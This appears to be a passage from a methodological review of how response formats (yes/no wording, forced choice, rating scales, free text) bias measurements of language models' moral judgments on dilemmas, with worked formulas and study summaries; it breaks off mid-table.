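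Centaur is a useful comparison because it shows that further training doesn't always create these biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to produce what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. That is plausible, since raters might prefer a chatbot that declines to endorse drastic acts. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and any of the several stages of chatbot training could be responsible. A pretrained model that answered at random would also show no bias, so the pretrained model's lack of bias is more informative if its answers otherwise depended on the dilemma.

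### Measuring the view and the format separately

Huang took his 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials and kept 19 of them word for word. He tested newer models and looked for what makes the answers change. His 1.35 million calls, including ratings, covered the same ten models in 23 configurations. The main results again cover 18 of the dilemmas.

Suppose the prompt is "Do you APPROVE throwing the switch? Answer ONLY with yes or no", and the model answers "no". That answer could come from a moral judgment against throwing the switch, a bias toward the word "no", or a bias toward the last option listed.

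The basic tool is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. In the simplest pair, "approve" in one prompt becomes "oppose" in the other. Huang always tracks the course with the better consequences, which in Dana's case is throwing the switch. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses this course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" does. Then:

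z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

A model that favours throwing the switch has a high p₊ and a high p₋. A tendency to answer "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋. Adding the two probabilities therefore cancels the effect of the format and leaves the stance, z, while subtracting them leaves the effect of the format, b. Both z and b range from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose the model answers "yes" to the approve question 30% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 80% of the time. Then p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.8, so:

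z = 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1

b = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5

The model leans very slightly towards throwing the switch and strongly towards answering "no". A researcher who used only the approve question would report that the model rejects throwing the switch 70% of the time, while one who used only the oppose question would report that it accepts doing so 80% of the time.

Because p₊ and p₋ must both lie between 0 and 1, |z| + |b| can't exceed 1. So if the format has a very large effect, the answers can't contain much information about the model's view.

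### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

In the example, b = −0.5 could come from the word "no" or from its place at the end of the prompt. To find out, Huang repeated the approve and oppose questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Call the format effect d₁ when "yes" comes first and d₂ when "no" comes first. Then:

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

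Suppose that d₁ = −0.5, as before, and d₂ = −0.3. The word effect is −0.4, a tendency towards "no". The position effect is −0.1, a weaker tendency towards whichever word comes last. The two effects add up to d₁.

The word effect could reflect a preference for the word "no" or for denying what the question proposes, because "yes" always affirms the proposal and "no" always denies it. To separate these explanations, Huang replaced the words with labels, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." He varied whether the verb was "approve" or "oppose", whether A or B meant yes, and which meaning came first, giving eight prompts for each dilemma.

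Someone with a firm view of Dana's choice would answer yes to four of the eight prompts, either the four approve prompts or the four oppose prompts. Someone who always picked A, or always picked the first option, would also answer yes four times, because each of these means yes in half of the prompts. If a model answers yes to more than half of the prompts, its stance, the letters and their order can't be the reason. Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment. On his scale, it equals twice the share of yes answers minus 1, so 75% yes answers would give +0.5.

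The labels let the model answer without producing "yes" or "no", but the prompt still contains both words in its explanation of what A and B mean.

### Sonnet 4.5 and Luna

The biases measured with this method differed greatly between models. The table gives results without extended reasoning. Luna is a version of GPT-5.6, and its position effect here is the total minus the word effect.

| Model | Total with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
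|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A total of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over the approve and oppose questions. By the limit above, its average stance in these answers was at most 0.09 from zero on a typical dilemma. Its ratings of the same dilemmas produced stances from −0.95 to +0.67, so the yes/no format hid nearly all of the distinctions the model made when it gave numbers. Reversing the printed order would have reduced the total to −0.49, still a large bias.

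Sonnet 4.5's bias seems to be about the word "no" rather than denial, because there was almost no verdict attachment with neutral labels. However, the model leaned towards B by 0.40, so replacing "yes" and "no" with letters introduced a smaller irrelevant preference. These estimates are less certain than the number of calls suggests, because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers for this model were complete enough to use, and the A/B results cover only 11 dilemmas.

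Luna's yes/no answers alone appear almost unbiased, but with neutral labels, 71% of its answers were affirmative, a verdict attachment of +0.42. The average stance in Huang's table implies that Luna gave affirmative answers to about 57% of the approve questions and 85% of the oppose questions. It also favoured affirmative answers when the labels were numbers, plus and minus signs or other symbols and words. Across five sets of labels and three levels of reasoning, its attachment ranged from +0.16 to +0.42, and all 15 confidence intervals excluded zero.

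Huang concludes that even a carefully balanced yes/no test can miss this bias, and that such a test would rank Luna among the best configurations and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. That ranking would be misleading, but the reason is uncertain. "Yes" is an affirmative answer, so a preference for affirmative verdicts should have raised Luna's word effect to about +0.42, but the observed effect was −0.03. Either Luna also preferred the word "no", which cancelled that preference, or its preference for affirmative verdicts was weaker when it could answer in plain words. If the second explanation is right, the neutral labels helped to create the bias, and the yes/no test didn't miss one in the yes/no answers.

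Other recent models resembled Luna. Sonnet 5 had a verdict attachment of +0.26 or +0.32, depending on its reasoning setting, and a total close to zero. Both Gemini models leaned towards whichever option came first, while all the sizable position effects in Claude models favoured the last option. The same model could lean the other way when the options were labelled differently.

These differences make it harder to explain the bias by chatbot training. Companies had trained all ten models to be assistants, but some strongly favored the word "no" while others hardly did. At most, such training makes a bias possible, and its direction and size depend on details that differ between models. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

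Huang states that every configuration had at least one bias whose confidence interval excluded zero. This is partly because he made so many estimates. His main display contains 276, of which about 14 would exclude zero by chance if no model had any bias. The actual number was 139, so the biases as a group are real. After he corrected for multiple tests and ignored effects of 0.05 or less, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning.

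### Why undecided models are easier to sway

The format had little effect when a model strongly favoured one course, and a large effect when it was nearly undecided. Part of this is arithmetic, since |b| can't exceed 1 − |z|. Huang describes the rest with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts a stance into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

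Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, estimated from its ratings rather than its yes/no answers. The format shifts the stance by m in one question and by −m in the other. The number s describes how gradually the answers change from "no" to "yes" as the stance changes. When s is small, even a weak preference produces a nearly certain answer.

Suppose that m = −0.2, which is a shift towards "no", and s = 0.2:

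| Stance (θ) | p₊ | p₋ | Format effect (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 (strongly in favour) | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

The format shifts the stance by the same amount in every row. The shift changes most of the answers on the undecided dilemma, but at 0.8 both probabilities are close to 1, so they differ little.

A model can therefore show a small average bias either because the format doesn't affect it or because the test contained few dilemmas on which it was undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and its estimated shift for the words "yes" and "no" was only −0.03. This is fairly good evidence that the words have little effect on its answers, although the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash also had small average effects, but it was close to undecided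 on only three dilemmas. Its fitted curve would give a word effect of about −0.54 on an evenly balanced dilemma.

Huang tested the curve by predicting how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas, half of them about AI. He based the predictions on the model's ratings of the new dilemmas and the values of m and s from the old ones, and fixed them before decoding any of the yes/no answers. The predicted average word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49; for position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. The curve did much worse on individual dilemmas, where the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. The average position effect from the old dilemmas also predicted the new average more accurately than the curve did. There is therefore good evidence for the general link between indecision and bias, but much less for the exact curve.

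The link could also affect comparisons with people. Suppose half of a group firmly believes that Dana should throw the switch and the other half firmly believes that she shouldn't. The group's average is evenly balanced, but rewording the question should change few answers because people are sure of them. A model whose average is evenly balanced on the same dilemma has no such certainty. This may explain some of the difference between people and models that Cheung and colleagues found, although it wouldn't explain why the models leaned towards "no" rather than "yes". Asking the same people both versions of a question, and how sure they were of their answers, would help show how much certainty matters.

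### More reasoning

Extended reasoning often reduced the largest biases. When the models worked through the problem before answering, the total moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. With maximum reasoning, every bias Huang measured in Opus 5 was small.

Reasoning didn't help equally with every kind of bias. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word effect did not clearly change. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and some of this model's answers had changed over time even under the same model name. GPT-5.4-mini's total was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with low reasoning and +0.11 with high reasoning.

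Luna's total stayed the same while its verdict attachment fell by about half:

| Luna's reasoning setting | Total with "yes" first | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Low | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| High | −0.09 | +0.22 |

A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that reasoning made no difference to Luna.

Reasoning may reduce a model's average bias by making the model more decisive rather than less sensitive to wording. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning lowered the average bias and reduced the estimated shift m by 59%, but s shrank by a similar proportion. The bias on a dilemma that divides the model evenly depends on the ratio m/s, which went from −1.11 to −1.21. According to the curve, the bias on such a dilemma would go from about −0.50 to about −0.54, so the wording would matter about as much as before.

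The reasoning setting that a researcher requests is also a poor guide to how much the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and Luna in 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. Comparing "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" may therefore mean comparing answers that the model produced in nearly the same way. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting how many reasoning tokens the model used.

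### Rewriting the whole question

Huang's pairs differ by a single verb, so they are easy to compare, but the method depends on "approve" and "oppose" being opposites. Cheung and colleagues usually rewrote the whole question to ask about the other action. In Dana's case, Huang's method would pair "Do you approve throwing the switch?" with "Do you oppose throwing the switch?" Cheung and colleagues' method would pair "Do you throw the switch?" with "Do you leave the switch alone?"

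In a supplement to the paper, Huang repeated the experiment with rewritten questions for three configurations, all without extended reasoning. He used questions from the earlier study where he could and wrote the rest in the same style.

| Measure | Verb changed | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, total | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Sonnet 4.5, word | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| Haiku 4.5, total | −0.74 | −0.94 |
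| Haiku 4.5, word | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Luna, word | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with A/B | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with +/− | +0.39 | +0.13 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with 1/2 | +0.38 | +0.07 |

Luna's verdict attachment shrank by roughly 0.3 with each set of labels, and the confidence intervals for the smaller values all included zero. The attachment may still exist under the rewritten questions, but the experiment no longer clearly detects it. Changes in the model over time are unlikely to explain the decrease. When Huang sent Luna identical prompts days or weeks apart, its answers matched the earlier ones 85.6% of the time, and the differences almost entirely cancelled out in its average stance.

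One possible reason is that Luna doesn't treat "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites. A person can approve of an act on balance but oppose it in the sense of having serious objections, and so might answer "yes" to both questions. It is much harder to see how Dana could both throw the switch and leave it alone. If this explanation is right, some of the +0.42 reflects the meaning of the verbs rather than a bias toward affirmative verdicts. Repeating the neutral-label test with other pairs, such as "support" and "reject", would show whether the effect depends on these particular verbs. The paper's supplement limits the +0.42 to the version in which only the verb changes, but the abstract reports it without this limit.

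The rewritten questions also brought Huang's results closer to those of Cheung and colleagues. All three configurations leaned towards the word "no", including Luna, which had not done so when only the verb changed. This is evidence that the earlier finding was not confined to models from 2024. It doesn't show that the bias is typical of newer models, because Huang chose Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from the configurations with the strongest tendency towards "no". He also did not give the rewritten questions to Sonnet 5, which had leaned slightly towards "yes" when only the verb changed.

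## Forced choice and rating scales

Balancing the wording of a question can cancel a preference for the word "no", but it can't reveal an answer that the options leave out. If Dana's dilemma comes with only two options, respondents can't say that both are permissible, both are wrong, she should do something else, or they don't know. A rating scale lets them express degrees and usually give a neutral answer, but each respondent has to decide what a 3 or a 5 means.

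### Adding a neutral option

*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses a typical forced choice. The prompt describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers ask about each pair in both orders and combine the counts. A combined result of 50% for each state could mean that the model is indifferent, that it treats the two as impossible to compare, or that it always answers "A".

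*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two more possible answers: "Equal Preference", meaning that the options are tied, and "Depends", meaning that the answer would vary with facts the question doesn't give. A forced choice requires an A or a B in both cases. When the models stated their preferences, they chose one of the two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The paper excludes neutral answers from its rankings because they would create too many ties, so its rankings of stated preferences use at most 52% of any model's answers.

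Tests of social bias suggest that a neutral option may matter less than this. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" to yes/no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons. Models used these options, but the preferences in their remaining answers rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model picks A in 60 of 100 forced choices and B in 40. With a neutral option, it picks A 30 times, B 20 times and the neutral option 50 times. A still gets 60% of the non-neutral answers, so the model still favours A over B, but it now endorses A in only 30% of all cases. The result may not carry over to moral dilemmas, because a model may decline to compare social groups for reasons unrelated to having a balanced view.

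### When the preferred answer is removed

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested how altruistic models are. In a pilot, each scenario had a selfish option, an altruistic option and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so Andric removed it.

The main study had 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Each of 24 models answered every scenario three times, with only "A" or "B". On average they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

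Andric argues that forced choices are necessary to prevent hedging and that they reveal preferences that hedging hides. A test on which every model gets the same score is useless for comparing models. Some situations also leave little room for compromise, such as the scenario in which someone must swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. But a balanced answer can be a definite view. For example, donating half of the $100 is a good answer.

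Suppose two models must each either keep or donate all of $100. One would ideally donate $40 and the other $60, and each picks the option closer to its ideal. The $40 model always keeps everything and scores 0%. The $60 model always donates everything and scores 100%, the same as a model that would ideally donate it all. The score shows whether a model's ideal donation is above or below $50, but very little about how altruistic the model is.

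The scenarios also differ in which answers they leave out. In one, the choices are to split $10 anonymously either as $10 and nothing or as $5 each. The equal split, which is the obvious balanced answer, is still available and counts as altruistic.

Andric's main conclusion is that models overestimate their own altruism. The models rated their agreement with 15 statements about themselves on a seven-point scale, and their mean rating of 5.65 converts to (5.65 − 1) / 6, or 77.5%. That is 11.9 points above the 65.6% from the forced choices. But the gap may come from the difference in format, since 77.5% is a position on a rating scale and 65.6% is a share of choices. A model that gave 6 to every altruistic statement would score 83%, and it could choose the altruistic option in all 17 scenarios or in only ten without contradicting itself.

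Comparing the models' rankings avoids this problem with units. The correlation between self-ratings and choices was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The paper also mentions, with few details, a pilot with eight models in which choices correlated with another measure at −0.63. Those can't be the same answers, because a correlation requires scores that vary.

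Forced choices may still be good enough for ranking models. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models forced choices about cultural values. The models' ranking was fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where individual scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But every version of the test was a forced choice, so we don't know whether the ranking would hold if a balanced option were added.

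### Adding a compromise

People often choose intermediate options too. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked which way of resolving a wartime dilemma was morally right. Participants could choose to sacrifice some, but not all, of the civilians to save more soldiers, but fewer than the maximum possible, as Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reply to Greene*. Of the 1,745 participants, 71% made a compromise judgment in at least one condition, so a choice between the two extremes would have misrepresented most participants at least once. The 71% is a share of participants, and the share of all answers that were compromises may differ.

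The judgments also satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a test of whether choices contradict each other. Roughly, someone who picks one outcome over another shouldn't later pick the rejected outcome when something better than her original choice is available. Passing this test makes random picking unlikely, but a habit of taking the halfway option can also satisfy the axiom, so the test alone doesn't rule that out.

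An extra option can also change how people see the original two. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, cite an experiment by Di Nucci (2013) that added self-sacrifice to the trolley dilemma, which would let Dana send the trolley towards herself. Participants became much less willing to divert it onto the one worker. A researcher therefore can't reconstruct the answers to a two-option question by deleting everyone who chose the third option.

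Choi and colleagues tested added options on people and models. They collected 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 about situations an AI system might face. Each dilemma had two original options, and they added a compromise and a "reframed" option. The compromise kept something important from both sides. The reframed option changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a new moral principle or a person the original options ignored. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

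Five people judged each dilemma, and the most common answer counted as the human choice. Fifteen models judged the same dilemmas, with the options in shuffled order. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which each chose one of the two added options:

| Who chose | Added options written by people | Added options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
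| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |

Across all 307 dilemmas, people chose an added option over both original ones 61% of the time on average, and models did so 60% of the time. These averages are close only because models chose the added options much less often than people did when people had written them, and much more often when GPT-5 had.

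GPT-5 may have written better options, which could explain part of the gap. In separate head-to-head comparisons by human evaluators, its compromises won 58% of the time and the human-written ones won 29%. But if quality explained the whole gap, the people judging the dilemmas should also have chosen GPT-5's options more often, and the difference for them was only 1.9 percentage points. Models may be more likely to choose options written by a model. The two groups of options also belonged to different dilemmas, which may have differed in how much they called for compromise, so Choi and colleagues treat the gap as descriptive. They could test whether it holds when the dilemmas are the same, because GPT-5 also wrote options for the 164 dilemmas with human-written ones.

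The instructions also favoured the added options. The prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and a compromise has an advantage on the last point. When Choi and colleagues gave 12 of the models a neutral prompt, all 12 chose the added options less often, and the average fell from 58% to 49% of dilemmas. The instructions therefore explain only part of the shift towards these options.

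Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more about the added options than about the original ones, but their data don't support this. The average model agreed with people in about 67% of the dilemmas where people chose an added option and about 50% of those where they chose an original one. But a model that chose an added option in 60% of dilemmas without reading any of them would agree with people 60% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. The actual models beat that baseline by about 7 points on the added options and 10 points on the original ones.

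Adding a compromise changes the dilemma as well as the response format. In Dana's case, "stop the trolley halfway" gives her a power that the vignette denies her, whereas "both are permissible" leaves the story unchanged. Someone who chooses a compromise also hasn't indicated which of the original options they would prefer if the compromise failed.

### What the points on a scale mean

Researchers who want finer distinctions than yes and no usually use rating scales, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. In *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?* (2020), people rated the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, and 4 meant "neither acceptable nor unacceptable". In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), 4 meant "permissible", on a scale where 1 meant "forbidden" and 7 meant "obligatory".

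Scales also differ in where acceptance begins. Participants in *Genetically-Driven Enhancement of Dopaminergic Transmission Affects Moral Acceptability in Females* (2017) rated proposed acts from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Any rating above 0 arguably means the act is somewhat acceptable, whereas the three lowest points in *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?* are all degrees of unacceptability. Someone who finds an act slightly acceptable would choose 5 on that scale, two thirds of the way up, but might reasonably choose 2 on the scale from 0 to 7, less than a third of the way up. If a researcher converted both ratings to percentages, the same view would seem much harsher on the scale from 0 to 7.

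Some researchers leave out the midpoint on purpose. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) used a six-point scale, from "not at all" to "definitely", so that participants couldn't give a neutral answer. This discourages people from choosing the middle to avoid thinking, but it also forces people with a neutral view to choose 3 or 4. Andric's models similarly had to choose between keeping $100 and donating it.

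A scale anchor can also combine two questions. The main text of *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* describes the top of its seven-point scale as "entirely acceptable or praiseworthy", but an appendix gives it as "completely acceptable". Scratching one's ear is entirely acceptable but not praiseworthy. With the longer wording, one respondent could rate it 7 because nothing is wrong with it, while another rates it 5 and saves the 7 for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, even though the two may agree about both acts.

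The study added emotions to short descriptions of acts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and recorded how the ratings changed. Among the positive emotions, compassion raised models' ratings the most. If 7 means "completely acceptable", this suggests that models consider an act more permissible when the person feels compassion. If it also means "praiseworthy", models may simply be giving the person credit for a good motive, which is reasonable and wouldn't show that emotion had distorted their view of the act. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, but separate scales for permissibility and praise would.

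### Turning ratings into verdicts

Studies often convert ratings into verdicts so that they can report what share of people consider an act wrong. Suppose 100 people rate Dana's act on the labelled scale from *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?*:

| Rating | Meaning | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely unacceptable | 10 |
| 2 | Moderately unacceptable | 12 |
| 3 | Slightly unacceptable | 16 |
| 4 | Neither | 20 |
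| 5 | Slightly acceptable | 18 |
| 6 | Moderately acceptable | 14 |
| 7 | Completely acceptable | 10 |

One researcher counts ratings of 1 to 3 as "wrong" because the people who gave them called the act unacceptable, and she reports 38%. Another counts ratings of 1 to 4 as "wrong", on the grounds that only people who call the act acceptable have approved it, and reports 58%. Both rules are defensible, but a majority condemns Dana only under the second.

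Leaving out the neutral answers gives 38 out of 80, or 47.5%. On a six-point scale, the 20 neutral people would have to choose a side, and the result could be anything from 38% to 58%. The more respondents choose 4, the more the result depends on how the researcher counts neutral answers. A model that gives many neutral ratings could agree or disagree with the human majority depending only on that choice.

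Researchers can avoid choosing the cut-off by convention if they ask the same people for both a yes-or-no answer and a rating. Participants in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* judged the footbridge and trolley dilemmas with a yes or no and then on the scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". A researcher with such data can look for the rating at which people switch from "no" to "yes". If most people who choose 3 also answer "no" and most who choose 4 answer "yes", the cut-off belongs between 3 and 4. But people who have just answered "yes" may choose a rating to match, which weakens the method.

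Isolating the effect of response format also requires both questions to use the same judgment term. *Genetically-Driven Enhancement of Dopaminergic Transmission Affects Moral Acceptability in Females* collected yes/no answers and ratings from the same people on 56 dilemmas, but the yes/no question asked whether they would do the action, while the rating question asked how acceptable it was. If someone answered "yes" and then gave a low rating, we couldn't tell whether the format or the question was responsible. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* used the same six-point scale for appropriateness and for what people would do, so format can't explain a difference between those two answers.

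A change in ratings can look like a change of verdict when no verdict has changed. The abstract of *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* states that emotions reversed binary moral judgments in up to 20% of cases. Each case involved four similar claims about what someone deserves, two reasonable and two unreasonable, and counted as reversed if the unreasonable claims ended up with a higher average rating than the reasonable ones. Suppose the average for the reasonable claims falls from 6 to 5.5 and the average for the unreasonable ones rises from 5.5 to 6. This counts as a reversal, even though the model rated both pairs acceptable before and after. If the averages instead fall from 5 and 4.5 to 3.5 and 3, both pairs go from acceptable to unacceptable, but this does not count as a reversal.

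### Asking with the scale in both directions

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effects of the rating scale by averaging answers over several versions of it. They gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use with people. Five of its nine statements are about impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help others regardless of how close they are to us, even if it takes great personal sacrifice. The other four are about instrumental harm, which means harming someone to help more people. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and agreement is always the more utilitarian answer.

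The researchers used six forms of the scale. Let a be the rating that would reflect only the model's view, n the effect of a preference for high numbers and d the effect of a preference for options printed last. After the scoring rule has converted every answer so that 7 means strong agreement, the forms give:

| Printed first | Number for "strongly agree" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 7 | a + n + d |
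| Strongly disagree | 1 | a − n + d |
| Strongly agree | 1 | a − n − d |
| Strongly agree | 7 | a + n − d |
| Strongly disagree | None (words only) | a + d |
| Strongly agree | None (words only) | a − d |

The six scores average to a, so both preferences cancel, though imperfectly near the ends of the scale. If a model's view is at 7, a preference for high numbers can't raise the rating in one direction but can still lower it in the other.

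A tendency to agree doesn't cancel out. It pushes the answer towards "strongly agree" wherever those words are printed and whatever number goes with them, so it adds the same amount to all six scores. A preference for the middle of the scale doesn't cancel out either, because "neither agree nor disagree" is in the middle of every version.

To detect a tendency to agree, researchers need statements expressing the opposite view, such as "It is never right to harm an innocent person, however many others it would help". Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and colleagues that compared opposed statements across 29 psychological questionnaires and 56 models. People who agreed more with one set agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. This pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the scale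 anchors. Not all the questionnaires were about morality, but the results are a good reason not to treat reversing the scale as a complete remedy.

This objection probably doesn't undermine the benchmark's main result. Ten of the 14 models with usable scores for impartial beneficence scored significantly higher than a sample of people, whose mean was 3.65. For instrumental harm, nine of 11 scored significantly lower than the human mean of 3.31. A general tendency to agree would raise both scores, so it can't explain why models tended to score higher than people on one scale and lower on the other. It could explain the results for Yi-6b, a small model that scored higher than people on both.

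A preference for the middle of the scale is harder to rule out. Marraffini and colleagues write that models highly endorse impartial beneficence, but the mean scores for Claude 3 Haiku (4.43) and Mixtral (4.21) were close to "neither agree nor disagree". The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are now of historical interest, but researchers can use the same method with newer models.

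Averaging can also make a model with no view look moderate. A model that always answers 7 on the four numbered forms gets two 7s and, after conversion, two 1s, for an average of 4. To guard against this, Marraffini and colleagues discarded 5 of their 30 scores because the answers varied too much, using a cut-off they chose by looking at a histogram. But their measure of variation combined the answers to different statements. A model that always gave 7 to one of the harm statements and 1 to the other three would have a standard deviation of 2.6. The scores they kept had standard deviations of at most about 1.9, and those they discarded had at least 2.28, so this model's score would probably have been discarded even though it always answered each statement the same way. Its answers might even be sensible, because the four statements use different terms (harm is "morally right", oppression "should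 be used", torture is "permissible" and deaths are "morally necessary").

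## Answers in free text

Respondents who answer in their own words can express views that a list of options might leave out, but someone then has to interpret each answer. Psychologists faced this trade-off decades ago, when they wanted to study people's moral reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Producing a reason and recognising one

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz has a dying wife, and a druggist is charging far more than Heinz can pay for the only drug that might save her. The interviewer asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, and kept asking why. Trained scorers then assigned the reasons to stages of moral development, from fear of punishment up to general principles of justice. The verdict mattered much less than the reasons. For example, "He shouldn't, because he'd go to prison" and "He should, because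 he'd be in trouble if he let her die" both get low scores, because both reasons are about avoiding punishment.

James Rest's Defining Issues Test, from the 1970s, replaced the interview with a questionnaire. In its original version, respondents read six stories, including Heinz's. For each one they rate how important 12 supplied considerations are and then rank the top four. The first gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, so the six stories give 60 points in all. The main score is the percentage of points that went to considerations from the highest stages:

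P = 100 × (points for principled considerations) / 60

Someone who gives 24 points to principled considerations scores 40.

Scores on the two tests reach correlations of about 0.6 or 0.7 in samples that mix teenagers with adults. Correlations are lower among people of similar age and education, partly because correlations shrink when respondents differ less. Even educated adults rarely give the most advanced kinds of reasons in interviews, but many of the same adults rank such reasons highly when they see them in print.

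Recognising a reason is easier than producing one because someone else has already thought of it and put it into words. Most people likewise understand many words they never use. An interview can therefore underrate people who have a principle in mind but can't express it. The questionnaire can overrate people who choose whatever sounds impressive, so Rest included some grand but meaningless statements to detect them.

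Language models rarely have trouble putting a reason into words, so the explanation for people doesn't directly apply to them. But in free text a model can discuss a dilemma at length without reaching a verdict, so a person or another model has to decide whether it reached one.

### When models don't have to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied how models answer when they do not have to pick an option. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most earlier studies with this test had forced models to choose one of the four. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and their forced answers depended on which instruction was used to make them choose. Their answers changed again when they could write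 open-ended responses.

The test is political. Some of its propositions, such as those on abortion, are also moral, but none involves judging an act in a vignette. Newer models have replaced all those in the study, so the size of the effect is now of historical interest.

Other studies disagree about how free text affects a model's apparent values. According to Didenko and colleagues, who cite these studies in defending their own use of forced choice, Kabir and colleagues found that effects of cultural alignment grew stronger without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found answers relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the paper on CDEval, an earlier test of cultural values, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. Six answers are very few, but the result resembles Andric's pilot, in which every model chose the balanced option.

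Didenko and colleagues also cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers look close to random after correction for order and label biases. That result comes from comparing corrected with uncorrected multiple-choice answers, so it isn't evidence about free text.

The weakest agreement in their review comes from STONIC, a study of 35 configurations of downloadable models. Within the same model, the median rank correlation between answers to a values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations was only 0.04 (n = 14), so the questionnaire answers barely predicted the free-text ones. But a questionnaire about general values and a set of concrete situations differ in content as well as format. A person who values honesty in general may still recommend a white lie to a friend.

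### Reddit posts without instructions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* avoids this problem by keeping the text the same. The researchers gave posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum to four models at temperature 0.4. The standard prompt asked for one of five verdicts, followed by a paragraph of explanation. The verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone, or no one was at fault, or that the post didn't give enough information.

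The researchers then changed the prompt in three ways. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate field for a developer's standing instructions), or sent the post with no instructions. In the last case, another model assigned the reply to one of the five categories. The table gives the flip rate against the standard prompt for 100 posts in their original wording. The first column instead gives the share of all 2,939 posts on which three runs of the standard prompt did not all agree.

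| Model | Disagreement between repeats | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Post alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
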